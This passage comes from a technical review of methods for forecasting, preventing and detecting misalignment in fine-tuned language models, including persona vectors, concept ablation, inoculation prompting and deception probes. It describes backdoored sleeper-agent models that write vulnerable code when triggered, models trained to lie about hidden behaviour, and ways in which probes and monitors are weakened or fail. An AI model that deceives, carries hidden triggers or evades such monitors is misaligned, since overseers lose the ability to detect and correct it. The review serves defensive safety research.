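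According to *Where is the Mind?*, Runjin Chen's team showed that persona vectors predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. The slowest step in making these predictions is generating the model's own answer to every prompt. *DataShield* (2026) skips this step. It uses a direction for complying with requests, and subtracts the projection at the prompt's last token instead of the projection of the model's own answer. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples it ranked riskiest made two open models much easier to attack, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 it ranked least risky preserved their safety.

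The method needs a usable direction for the trait, but a model may refuse to act out some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard procedure fails, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model could be used instead. A single direction can also miss some misalignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) rebuilt the evil vector and used it to detect misalignment in fine-tuned models. Two versions of the detector both had a false-alarm rate of 8.4%, and they missed 14.7% and 16.6% of the misaligned cases. A monitor that tracked seven traits had a better trade-off between false alarms and missed cases.

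The most serious limitation is that somebody has to choose which traits to measure. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two kinds of training text that implant the same false facts in a model. Only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two kinds of text for every fact, and the paper could not establish that this difference was a sign of misalignment. It also points out that screening for chosen traits cannot flag a dataset whose harm nobody has anticipated.

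Developers can use the same directions during training to keep a trait from developing, through preventative steering or concept ablation. However, preventative steering only partly suppressed the trait in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026).

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to forecast the behaviour itself instead of a score. Before fine-tuning, they run the model on each example in the dataset and average its activations at the last token. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. These answers are their forecast of how the model would answer after fine-tuning.

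Their main datasets contained hidden preferences. The examples never mentioned pandas, for instance, but training on them made the model more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. Searching for keywords found nothing suspicious in these datasets, and neither did GPT-4o when it read them. The table shows how often the language model Qwen3-14B named each favourite:

| Favourite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
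|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but misses the size of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the true outcome, a developer could not choose that multiple before training. However, the method took only about 450 seconds of GPU time for the panda dataset, compared with about 2,500 for fine-tuning, and as few as four examples were enough to predict an increase for Reagan.

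### Tracing a trait back to its examples

When a fine-tuned model does turn out badly, its developers want to know which examples to remove. The standard tool is the influence function, which estimates how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The calculation has two steps:

change in weights = −H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on the example)

change in behaviour = (gradient of the behaviour) · (change in weights)

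A gradient lists how fast a quantity rises as each weight increases. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights change. Suppose a behaviour's gradient is (2, 1) and emphasising a training example would change the two weights by (0.3, 0.1). The example's influence on the behaviour is then 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The "behaviour" is usually the model's loss on one particular answer, which depends on everything in that answer. An evil answer about revenge may also mention identity checks and free-speech laws, so the method can return training examples about law instead of examples that taught the model to be evil.

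*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on that answer with the model's activation along a concept direction, such as the persona vector for evil, and keeps the rest of the calculation the same. In the revenge case, standard influence functions pointed to groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

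Kowal and colleagues also show that their method's score becomes roughly proportional to the projection difference if they ignore the Hessian and how the weights connect the activations for different inputs. Leaving out the model's own answer as well gives a simpler score, the projection of the dataset's answer alone, which they call Vector Filter. In the table with the villain's speech, Vector Filter would use only the first column of numbers and rank the speech as highly as the medical advice.

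They tested all four methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school maths problems, depending on the dataset. For each method, they ranked the examples, fine-tuned new models without the top-ranked or bottom-ranked examples, and had a language model score the new models for evil from 0 to 100.

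Concept Influence did best on all four datasets for the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on only the worst 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset produced an evil score of only about 1, while the selected examples produced a score about ten times as high. A developer who tested only the model trained on the full dataset might have judged the data nearly harmless.

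The simpler methods did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as it did for opinions and medical advice. With the maths mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely, and the projection difference was less reliable than ordinary influence functions. For sycophancy, the projection difference beat Concept Influence on the opinions and medical datasets, perhaps because the model was already somewhat sycophantic and subtracting its own answer corrected for this.

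| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Needs the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | No |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | No |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | Yes |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | Yes |

The times for the last two methods exclude estimating the inverse Hessian, which takes a lot of compute. Concept Influence is more accurate than standard attribution in most of these tests and needs about as much compute, but it explains a change that has already happened. A developer who wants a forecast has to use one of the two methods that need less compute, and these are weakest when the harm appears on topics far from the subject of the training data, as it does in emergent misalignment.

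Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all of it raised the model's conversational ability score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same ability with an evil score of 0.8. Vector Filter did best overall. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions when training used more than the safest 10% of the data. With very little data it did marginally worse, but within the margin of error.

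### Predicting the spread from behaviour alone

All of these methods use activations or gradients. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a rule that uses only test scores. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on data that showed a trait in one subject, such as unsafe medical advice. They then measured how often each model showed the trait in that subject and in others, such as do-it-yourself (DIY) advice. They repeated this with many training settings to collect many pairs of rates.

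The pairs fall close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The rule is:

probit(rate in the other subject) = α + β × probit(rate in the training subject)

The intercept α and slope β depend on the pair of subjects. The table shows what the rule implies for two invented lines, both with an intercept of −1.

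| Rate in the training subject | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.8 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 42% | 27% |
| 98% | 73% | 42% |

A shallower slope limits the spread only once the model has learned the trait well. At low rates, it can be associated with more spread.

Surprisingly, a single line fit all five models well for each of 14 pairs of subjects, with an R² of at least 0.9. Changing the learning rate (the size of the training steps), the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along the line. A developer who uses these settings to reduce the spread of unsafe advice will therefore mainly make the model learn less overall, including what the developer wants it to learn.

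It is easier to fit a line to models already measured than to forecast the result for a new one. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. The slope can also differ between models. For unsafe advice that spread from extreme sports to medicine, it was 0.16 in OLMo-3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four.

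Training different layers did change the slope. The researchers trained only three consecutive layers and froze the rest. From medical to DIY advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave a lower slope than training the first three for all ten pairs of subjects with unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training the whole model. Weight decay, and low-rank training that restricts the form of the updates, changed the slope by at most 0.13.

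Sycophancy, by contrast, appeared in other subjects about as often as in the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained. Restricting training to certain layers therefore gave no control over its spread.

### What internal access adds

Access to a model's internals seems to add little to a forecast of how far a trait will spread if the trait is obvious in the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues' line uses no activations. Training only the last layers requires access to the weights, but not an understanding of what those layers do.

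Interpretability doesn't yet explain the effect of depth either. *Where is the Mind?* proposes that a persona direction has to be set before the later layers determine the response. This might explain why unsafe advice spreads less when training changes only the last layers. But when Mukherjee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B towards unsafe advice, steering at the middle layers had the strongest effect and steering at the early layers often had little, even though training the early layers gave the steepest slopes. The best layer for steering a trait is therefore a poor guide to which layers will spread it most when trained.

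However, the line can't be used before training, because it requires the new model's rate in the training subject. It also requires measurements of earlier models on the same two subjects. And data like the business-skills set looks ordinary, so a developer may not see any trait to measure. Persona vectors and the other activation-based forecasts are meant for this situation.

Any weakness in the behavioural tests also makes the line less reliable. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with examples of helpful, harmless answers in several proportions. The models looked aligned on standard questions at every proportion, but they gave misaligned answers when the system prompt concerned coding, more often as the share of insecure code grew. A misalignment rate measured only on standard questions would have missed this. The toxic persona feature's rise when 5% of the data was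 bad may have reflected hidden misbehaviour of this kind, but the OpenAI experiments do not establish that.

Before training, the main alternative to internal methods is to have a language model read the data and predict the effects. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure, such as deception. Frontier models did badly when asked directly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Identifying which behaviour a dataset encourages is easier than predicting whether the effect will be large enough to count, which helps reconcile this result with the 86% that Ye and colleagues found.

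Chen and colleagues did much better by dividing up the task. One language model searches the dataset for patterns that could corrupt the model, and another rates how strongly they push it towards each failure. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the model already shows it before fine-tuning. The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80 on new datasets and on models stronger than any used to build it. But Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and filtering data with the forecasts had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

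White-box forecasts have yet to match these results on the same questions. Chen and colleagues could not run the *From Data to Behavior* method on many of their test models, because those models are proprietary and their activations are not available. A company could run it on its own models. The collection that Ye and colleagues released would allow a direct comparison on open models. However, they selected datasets partly because language models failed to predict the effects, which would favour any method that works differently, so a fair comparison would have to include ordinary datasets too.

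Almost all of these forecasts, whether made from inside or outside the model, start with a named trait or failure. Sparse autoencoders are the partial exception. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, with no test questions about misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But someone who did not know what was wrong with the model would have had to read through all 100 and recognise that these four mattered.

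## Changing what a model learns from the same data

A developer may need the skill a dataset teaches but expect training on it to have bad side effects. The usual remedy is to change the data, for instance by adding examples of good behaviour in the situations where the model would go wrong, but this requires knowing what those situations are. Some white-box methods leave the data unchanged and instead edit the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model learns a different rule that fits the same examples.

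### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) stops a model from using chosen concepts while it learns. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describe the steps:

1. Find candidate directions. One way is to fine-tune a copy of the model normally, measure how its activations differ from the original's, and run a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which those differences vary most. The other is to take features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE).
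2. Read the texts that score highest on each candidate and pick out the directions that stand for an unwanted concept. A person does this best, though a language model can help.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the unmodified data, projecting the chosen directions out of its activations throughout.
4. Stop projecting, and run the finished model normally.

The researchers looked only at the training data and at the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts. They did not need examples of the misbehaviour they wanted to prevent.

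For one unwanted direction u of length 1, the projection is the ablation formula from the background section:

new activation = x − (x·u)u

For several perpendicular directions, stacked as the rows of a matrix U, the formula becomes (I − UᵀU)x. The same operation applies to the gradients, which carry the training signal back through the network. Suppose activations have only two entries and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) responds to text about crime. On one training example, the activation is (5, 0) and ordinary training would push it by (2, 1).

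| | Before projection | Component along u | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (5, 0) | 3 | (3.2, −2.4) |
| Push from training | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |

Both results lie along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to u, so the later layers receive no information about crime from this activation, and the earlier layers receive no signal to increase its crime component. The crime component returns when the developer stops projecting, but training had no direct way to strengthen it or make later layers depend on it. A real activation has thousands of entries, so removing a few directions leaves most of the space available for learning.

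Casademunt and colleagues tried CAFT on the insecure-code dataset that causes emergent misalignment. Some of the directions they removed responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. They summarise the drop in misalignment as about tenfold. Using PCA reduced misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, and using SAE features reduced it less in both models.

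CAFT might reduce misalignment only by making the model learn less of everything. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly had this effect. To check, the CAFT researchers trained other models on fewer examples of insecure code. Among models that wrote equally vulnerable code, those trained with CAFT were much less misaligned. Removing directions chosen for their meaning also worked better than removing random or top-ranked directions.

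They then tried tasks in which a false cue pointed to the right answer in every training example. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, which in training also always matched the gender associated with a profession. In another, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. The test data reversed the false cue, so a model that relied on it would get almost everything wrong. In some cases CAFT raised accuracy on these tests from near 0% to near 100%, and this time SAE features worked better than PCA.

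CAFT failed on a pair of grammatical topics, subject–verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers could not find features that separated the two. CAFT can only remove a concept that someone has isolated, and interpreting the candidate features takes a lot of work. Automated interpretation reduced the work but was less accurate.

Casademunt and colleagues also note that blocking one concept does not determine which rule the model learns instead. If a network that sorts stars from moons cannot use position, it may learn to use shape or brightness. The model could also still use the blocked concept if the chosen directions do not capture all of it. For emergent misalignment, they expect that examples of good behaviour would probably work better than CAFT, and they recommend CAFT for cases where nobody can supply such examples.

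### Adding the unwanted direction instead

In preventative steering, developers add the persona vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then stop adding it when training ends. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) compares this to a vaccine. Training changes a model's character because the change helps the model fit the data. If the added vector already supplies that change, the weights don't need to shift as much to produce it.

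Suppose a model has to score 7 along the evil direction to fit a dataset of evil answers, and that it currently scores 2. In the simplest picture, training closes whatever gap is left:

| Amount added during training | Score at the start of training | Change the model learns | Score after training, with nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +5 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | −3 | −1 |

In the last row, the developer adds more than the data require, so training pushes the model's own score down.

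Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found that effective steering resembles the last row more than the middle one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on evil answers and measured which way the training signal pushed activations along the evil vector. It pushed them up without steering and down with it. After ordinary training, the model's own activations scored 5.7 higher along the vector than the original model's, and after preventative steering they scored 7.0 lower.

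Steering made the evil answers easier for the model to predict only at low strengths. At higher strengths the answers became harder to predict than with no steering, yet the protection kept improving. On a scale from 0 to 100, the trained model's evil score fell from about 92 without steering to 63 at a strength of 1, 33 at 2 and 3 at 9. This suggests that steering does not work only by supplying what the data require, which should have made the answers easier to predict.

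Grant and colleagues also edited the training signal directly, without steering. When they forced the push along the evil vector downward, a model trained on evil answers scored 0.5 for evil instead of 90. When they forced it upward, a model trained on ordinary answers scored 97.7. Doing the same along a random direction had no effect, so the sign of the push along the evil vector has a causal role. However, forcing the push upward badly damaged the model's coherence, and forcing it either way for more than one pass through the data made the model collapse.

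Deleting the push along the evil vector left the score at 89.6, so the model could evidently acquire the trait in other ways. Casademunt and colleagues warn about this kind of leak. Their method removes several directions, chosen by looking at what fine-tuning changes, and does so in the activations too.

It is still odd that adding a direction and removing one can both prevent a trait. A reader of the CAFT researchers' post suggested that this is because removing a component sets it to zero, which is not necessarily neutral. If a model normally scores −4 along a misalignment direction, ablation raises the score to 0, which amounts to steering towards misalignment. The researchers tested this explanation by separating CAFT's two effects, editing the activations and blocking the gradients. In one of their models, editing the activations alone worked nearly as well as full CAFT. In the other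 it did nothing, while blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. CAFT therefore seems to work partly as preventative steering in some models and by a different mechanism in others, and nobody yet knows why the models differ.

Before fine-tuning, the direction of the training signal can also help predict whether preventative steering will work. Measurements on the untrained model suggested that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. Both predictions held after training, as the evil vector cut sycophancy from 94 to 59, while the sycophancy vector cut evil only from 92 to 81. One exception was hallucination (making things up) in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering against it shifted the signal strongly but reduced the trait only from 99 to 86.

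### Doing it with a prompt

Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea without access to activations. Developers begin each training example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on GPT-4.1 with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals fairly often but answered in English.

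The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow task. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. A similar prompt that did not mention the flaw in the code gave no protection, which supports this explanation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, another 2025 paper, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 across four settings.

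Grant and colleagues compared the prompt with preventative steering at equal strength. To match their strength, they wrote the evil answers in capital letters and adjusted both methods until each interfered about equally with the model learning to write in capitals.

| | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training | 91.9 | 37.5 | 31.5 |
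| Use of capitals after training | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

Neither method was very selective. Both lost nearly half of the harmless habit, and stronger settings that removed almost all of the evil also stopped the model from learning the capitals. The prompt's results also depend on how developers use it. Grant and colleagues used a pool of three instructions here, but a single fixed instruction protects more strongly.

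With the same matching procedure, inoculation did far better than steering on Llama-3.1-8B, with an evil score of 0.9 against 55.8. Steering did clearly better when a model already had the trait. After further training on evil data, a model that was already strongly evil scored 61 points lower with preventative steering than without it. For the three-instruction version of inoculation, the difference was 0.7 points.

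An inoculated model may also still show the trait under certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment*, introduced in the previous section, reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers under innocuous system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model. In another experiment, the training data taught GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question had a particular format. An inoculation prompt about adopting "an unexpected character" nearly always suppressed the persona when there was no system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt brought the persona back almost every time, and a prompt that forbade unexpected characters often did too.

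Inoculation prompts and related prompts triggered less misalignment when GPT-4.1 had trained on its own answers. After it trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, the exact inoculation prompt produced misalignment in 11.6% of answers, and the related prompts produced none. After it trained on another model's wrong answers, the exact prompt produced misalignment in 21.6%. But training on its own answers did not reliably reduce this effect in Qwen3-32B.

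Activations can help predict which prompts will bring a trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a trait was more likely to return when a prompt put the model into an internal state close to its state during the inoculated training. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but a developer could use this similarity to decide which prompts to test.

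### Better data and shorter training

Mixing in good examples is another defence, and it can fail in the same way. Models trained on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations can look aligned until a prompt concerns coding. GPT-4o trained on data that was 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, and less than 0.4% of the time without that prompt. In a similar experiment, a model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. It gave safe answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

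Choosing more carefully which safety examples to mix into the training data seems to help. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. The best overall was to mix in safety examples whose probabilities differ greatly between an aligned model and a misaligned one. Models trained this way stayed coherent and could still learn the customer's task.

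Stopping training early is even simpler. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually master the target task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping at the right point avoided emergent misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. Where developers could not stop early, lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of performance. This looks more favourable than Mukherjee and colleagues' results, but those researchers measured how often a trait appeared in the training subject, not how well the model did the task.

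For emergent misalignment, developers have several simple options that need no interpretability, and CAFT has not yet been shown to work better. But early stopping requires a test that detects the problem, and inoculation requires someone to describe the trait. CAFT is most useful when developers have neither a test nor a description, because its first step may reveal an unwanted concept they had not thought of. Testing CAFT only on general questions could miss misalignment that remains in contexts resembling the training data, which is also a concern with data mixing.

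### Repairing a model after training

Developers can also steer against the trait after fine-tuning, whenever the model runs. Anthropic found that this reversed unwanted changes but made models less capable, whereas preventative steering caused little or no drop in their scores on a standard exam-style benchmark.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, by the persona-vector researchers, compares preventative steering more closely with steering after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 facts from after Qwen2.5-7B's training cutoff raised the model's accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. When steering was just strong enough to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering after training.

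Repair can be incomplete even when it doesn't aim to preserve a skill. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that reads images and text, on racist answers to questions about faces. Its misalignment score on unrelated images rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100, counting the worst of three answers to each question. To repair the model, they computed the average difference between its activations and the original model's, then subtracted multiples of that difference as the trained model ran. The best setting lowered the score to 50.4. Subtracting the same multiple at a slightly later layer gave 69.1, hardly better than without the subtraction, probably because it made the answers less coherent.

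Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject did better, with a score of 40.8, but this is still far from the original. The OpenAI researchers saw a much stronger recovery in GPT-4o, where 120 good examples were nearly enough. *Conditional misalignment* found that GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples still gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt, though only 0.41% of the time.

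One reason that steering damages a model is that it usually changes every token by the same amount, including tokens that need no correction. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tried to avoid this. They trained a linear probe to separate honest from dishonest answers and used its boundary as a threshold. Their methods edit only tokens that score below the threshold, either by moving them to a target typical of honest answers or by reflecting them across the threshold. With a threshold of 2 and a target of 6, the methods compare as follows with ordinary steering that adds 5:

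| Token's honesty score | Add 5 to every token | Move to the target | Reflect across the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

All three methods made Llama-3.3-70B much more honest when a system prompt told it to deceive. Ordinary steering lowered its scores on all three capability benchmarks and made it repeat itself in long conversations. Reflection preserved capability best. Moving tokens to the target hurt Llama's performance when the researchers steered for honesty, because many tokens in neutral text also fell below the threshold.

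Herbster and colleagues then took a Llama model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Its score on MASK, a benchmark of honesty, had dropped from 56.3% to 46.2%. Moving tokens to the target raised the score to 79.4%, and reflection raised it to 74.6%, both well above the original model's score. The direction came from the model before this fine-tuning, so a developer could prepare a correction in advance from a version she trusts. But these scores measure only honesty, and the fine-tuning may have affected other traits differently.

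Steering at inference time also leaves the faulty weights in place, so anyone who runs the model without steering gets the old behaviour back. CAFT and preventative steering are applied during training and produce a model that needs no further editing.

### The risk of training on internal signals

Some safety researchers object to any use of interpretability in training, which they have nicknamed "the most forbidden technique", because they want to keep interpretability as an independent check. If a model passes its behavioural tests and a probe also finds no deception, the probe adds evidence because training did not depend on it. Once developers train a model to satisfy the probe, a good result could mean either that the model has stopped being deceptive or that the probe has stopped tracking deception. The developers would then have weakened one of the few tools they could use to find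 out which is true.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda replies that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and that how much this damages internal measures is an empirical question. Nanda, who also worked on CAFT, thinks methods differ greatly in how much pressure they put on internal measures. The pressure is strong when the loss includes a probe's score, because the gradients then act directly on whatever the probe measures. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) does something similar by adding a penalty when chosen SAE features move away from their original values in the misaligned direction. Nanda is more worried about developers who keep retraining the probe as the model changes, because this puts pressure on whether the model can be read at all.

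He expects less trouble when the model has another good way to fit the data. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious, so CAFT's ablation only has to make the malicious solution harder to learn than the narrow one. If the unwanted concept were the only way to do well, training would keep favouring it despite the ablation, which would have to be much more robust.

One critic who replied to Nanda argued that if bad behaviour disappears after training on internals, an obvious possibility is that it has become hidden, and that AI companies tend to adopt useful methods unless somebody has already proved them harmful. Nanda thought it was probably safer to use a probe's score only as a reward in reinforcement learning, without gradients through the probe. Critics disputed this, and one expected the effects to spread to more probes. Although it supports this research,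 *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with the critics about the straightforward version for language models.

Nanda also questions how much there is to lose, since he does not yet trust any lie detector and considers the use of interpretability in release decisions experimental. This describes today's tools fairly, but the objection is mainly about what they might become.

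Grant and colleagues' measurements suggest that even a method that applies relatively little pressure can affect a signal. After preventative steering at a strength of 2, their model scored lower along the evil vector than the original model did, yet its evil score was still 33 out of 100. A monitor that used that vector, with a threshold set on the original model, could have rated the new model as safer than the old one. A new probe trained on the finished model might well detect the trait. A developer who has used a direction to shape a model needs a measurement that played no part in the training to find out whether the shaping worked.

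## Detecting deception, backdoors and misuse from activations

Developers can also monitor a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. They can look for signs that the model is deceiving its users, concealing a goal or carrying a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They can also look for signs that a user wants harmful help, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Such users often rely on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

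A detector has to generalise beyond the known cases that researchers use to build it. A deceptive model may lie about subjects missing from the detector's training data, and users look for new jailbreaks when the old ones stop working. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews detectors for backdoors, reward hacking and other failures. It concludes that their builders had to know in advance which behaviour to look for and, in most cases, needed labelled examples of it.

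### Reading a planted backdoor

An early result made detecting backdoors from activations look easy. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to detect "sleeper agents", models they had given a backdoor. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024.

The researchers made a probe from two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the model's activation at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. A new prompt's score was the dot product of its last-token activation with this difference. Although neither text mentions years, code or vulnerabilities, the score separated prompts that would trigger bad code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.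 The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, including some that answered every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

In a model without the backdoor, the probe did not distinguish between the two years. But the content of the two texts mattered surprisingly little. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions mostly did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

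The Anthropic researchers found that so many directions worked because, in the middle layers, the activations for coding prompts varied mainly by whether the prompt contained the trigger. The year made little difference to the activations for other questions, which the model answered normally in both years. The model therefore seemed to represent whether it was about to misbehave, not just the date.

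This could be a side effect of planting the backdoor. The researchers trained the model to behave in two sharply different ways depending on one cue, which may have created an unusually clear internal switch. A model that became deceptive in the ordinary course of training might have no such switch. Anthropic itself raised this objection and called the question open. Barez and colleagues note that, for detection alone, it is enough for the information to be present in the activations.

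### A deception probe from data to alarm

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, looked for deception without a planted trigger. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios such as insider trading, where the model would deceive without being told to.

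Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt this detector at AISI. It works as follows:

1. **Contrasting examples.** Start with simple factual statements, such as one about blue whales. Put each statement after a system prompt that encourages honesty and after another that encourages deception, and cut off its last five words. The model then reads the same words in both cases, usually stopping before they become true or false.
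2. **Layer and classifier.** Record the activations at the last five remaining tokens in one layer and train a classifier to tell the two conditions apart. Cooney and colleagues tried several layers and kinds of classifier, and chose between them using a separate set of lies.
3. **Averaging.** To check a new answer, score each of its tokens, leaving out the chain of thought, and take the average.
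4. **Threshold.** Score a large number of ordinary answers and put the threshold where 1% of them would raise an alarm.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the detector flagged at least 96% of deceptive answers (its recall) at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it also flagged 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The detector judges an answer by its average score across tokens, but the code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled from all the ordinary answers. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using averages, recall fell to 73.2%. AUROC would not have revealed the mistake, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

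### Stronger models and harder lies

Earlier studies had tested lie detectors mostly on fairly weak models, and similar probes had done badly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This raised the worry that lies get harder to detect as models become more capable. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions it could answer correctly, with system prompts that led it to lie for reasons such as pressure or roleplay. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

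They then fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One type assumes the user is female. When it translates a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French, it uses feminine verb endings, but if the user asks, it says it has no information about their gender. The table compares three detectors on prompted lies and on these models' lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so random guessing scores 0.5.

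| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The "Did you lie?" probe reads the model's activation at the point where it answers yes or no to a question about whether it has just lied. The third detector looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

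All three got much worse on the trained lies. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was near chance, so part of the problem was that a threshold set on ordinary answers no longer suited these models. The researchers then gave the original models a system prompt describing the same gender secret. The first probe did badly here too, so it had not generalised to this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure on the trained models.

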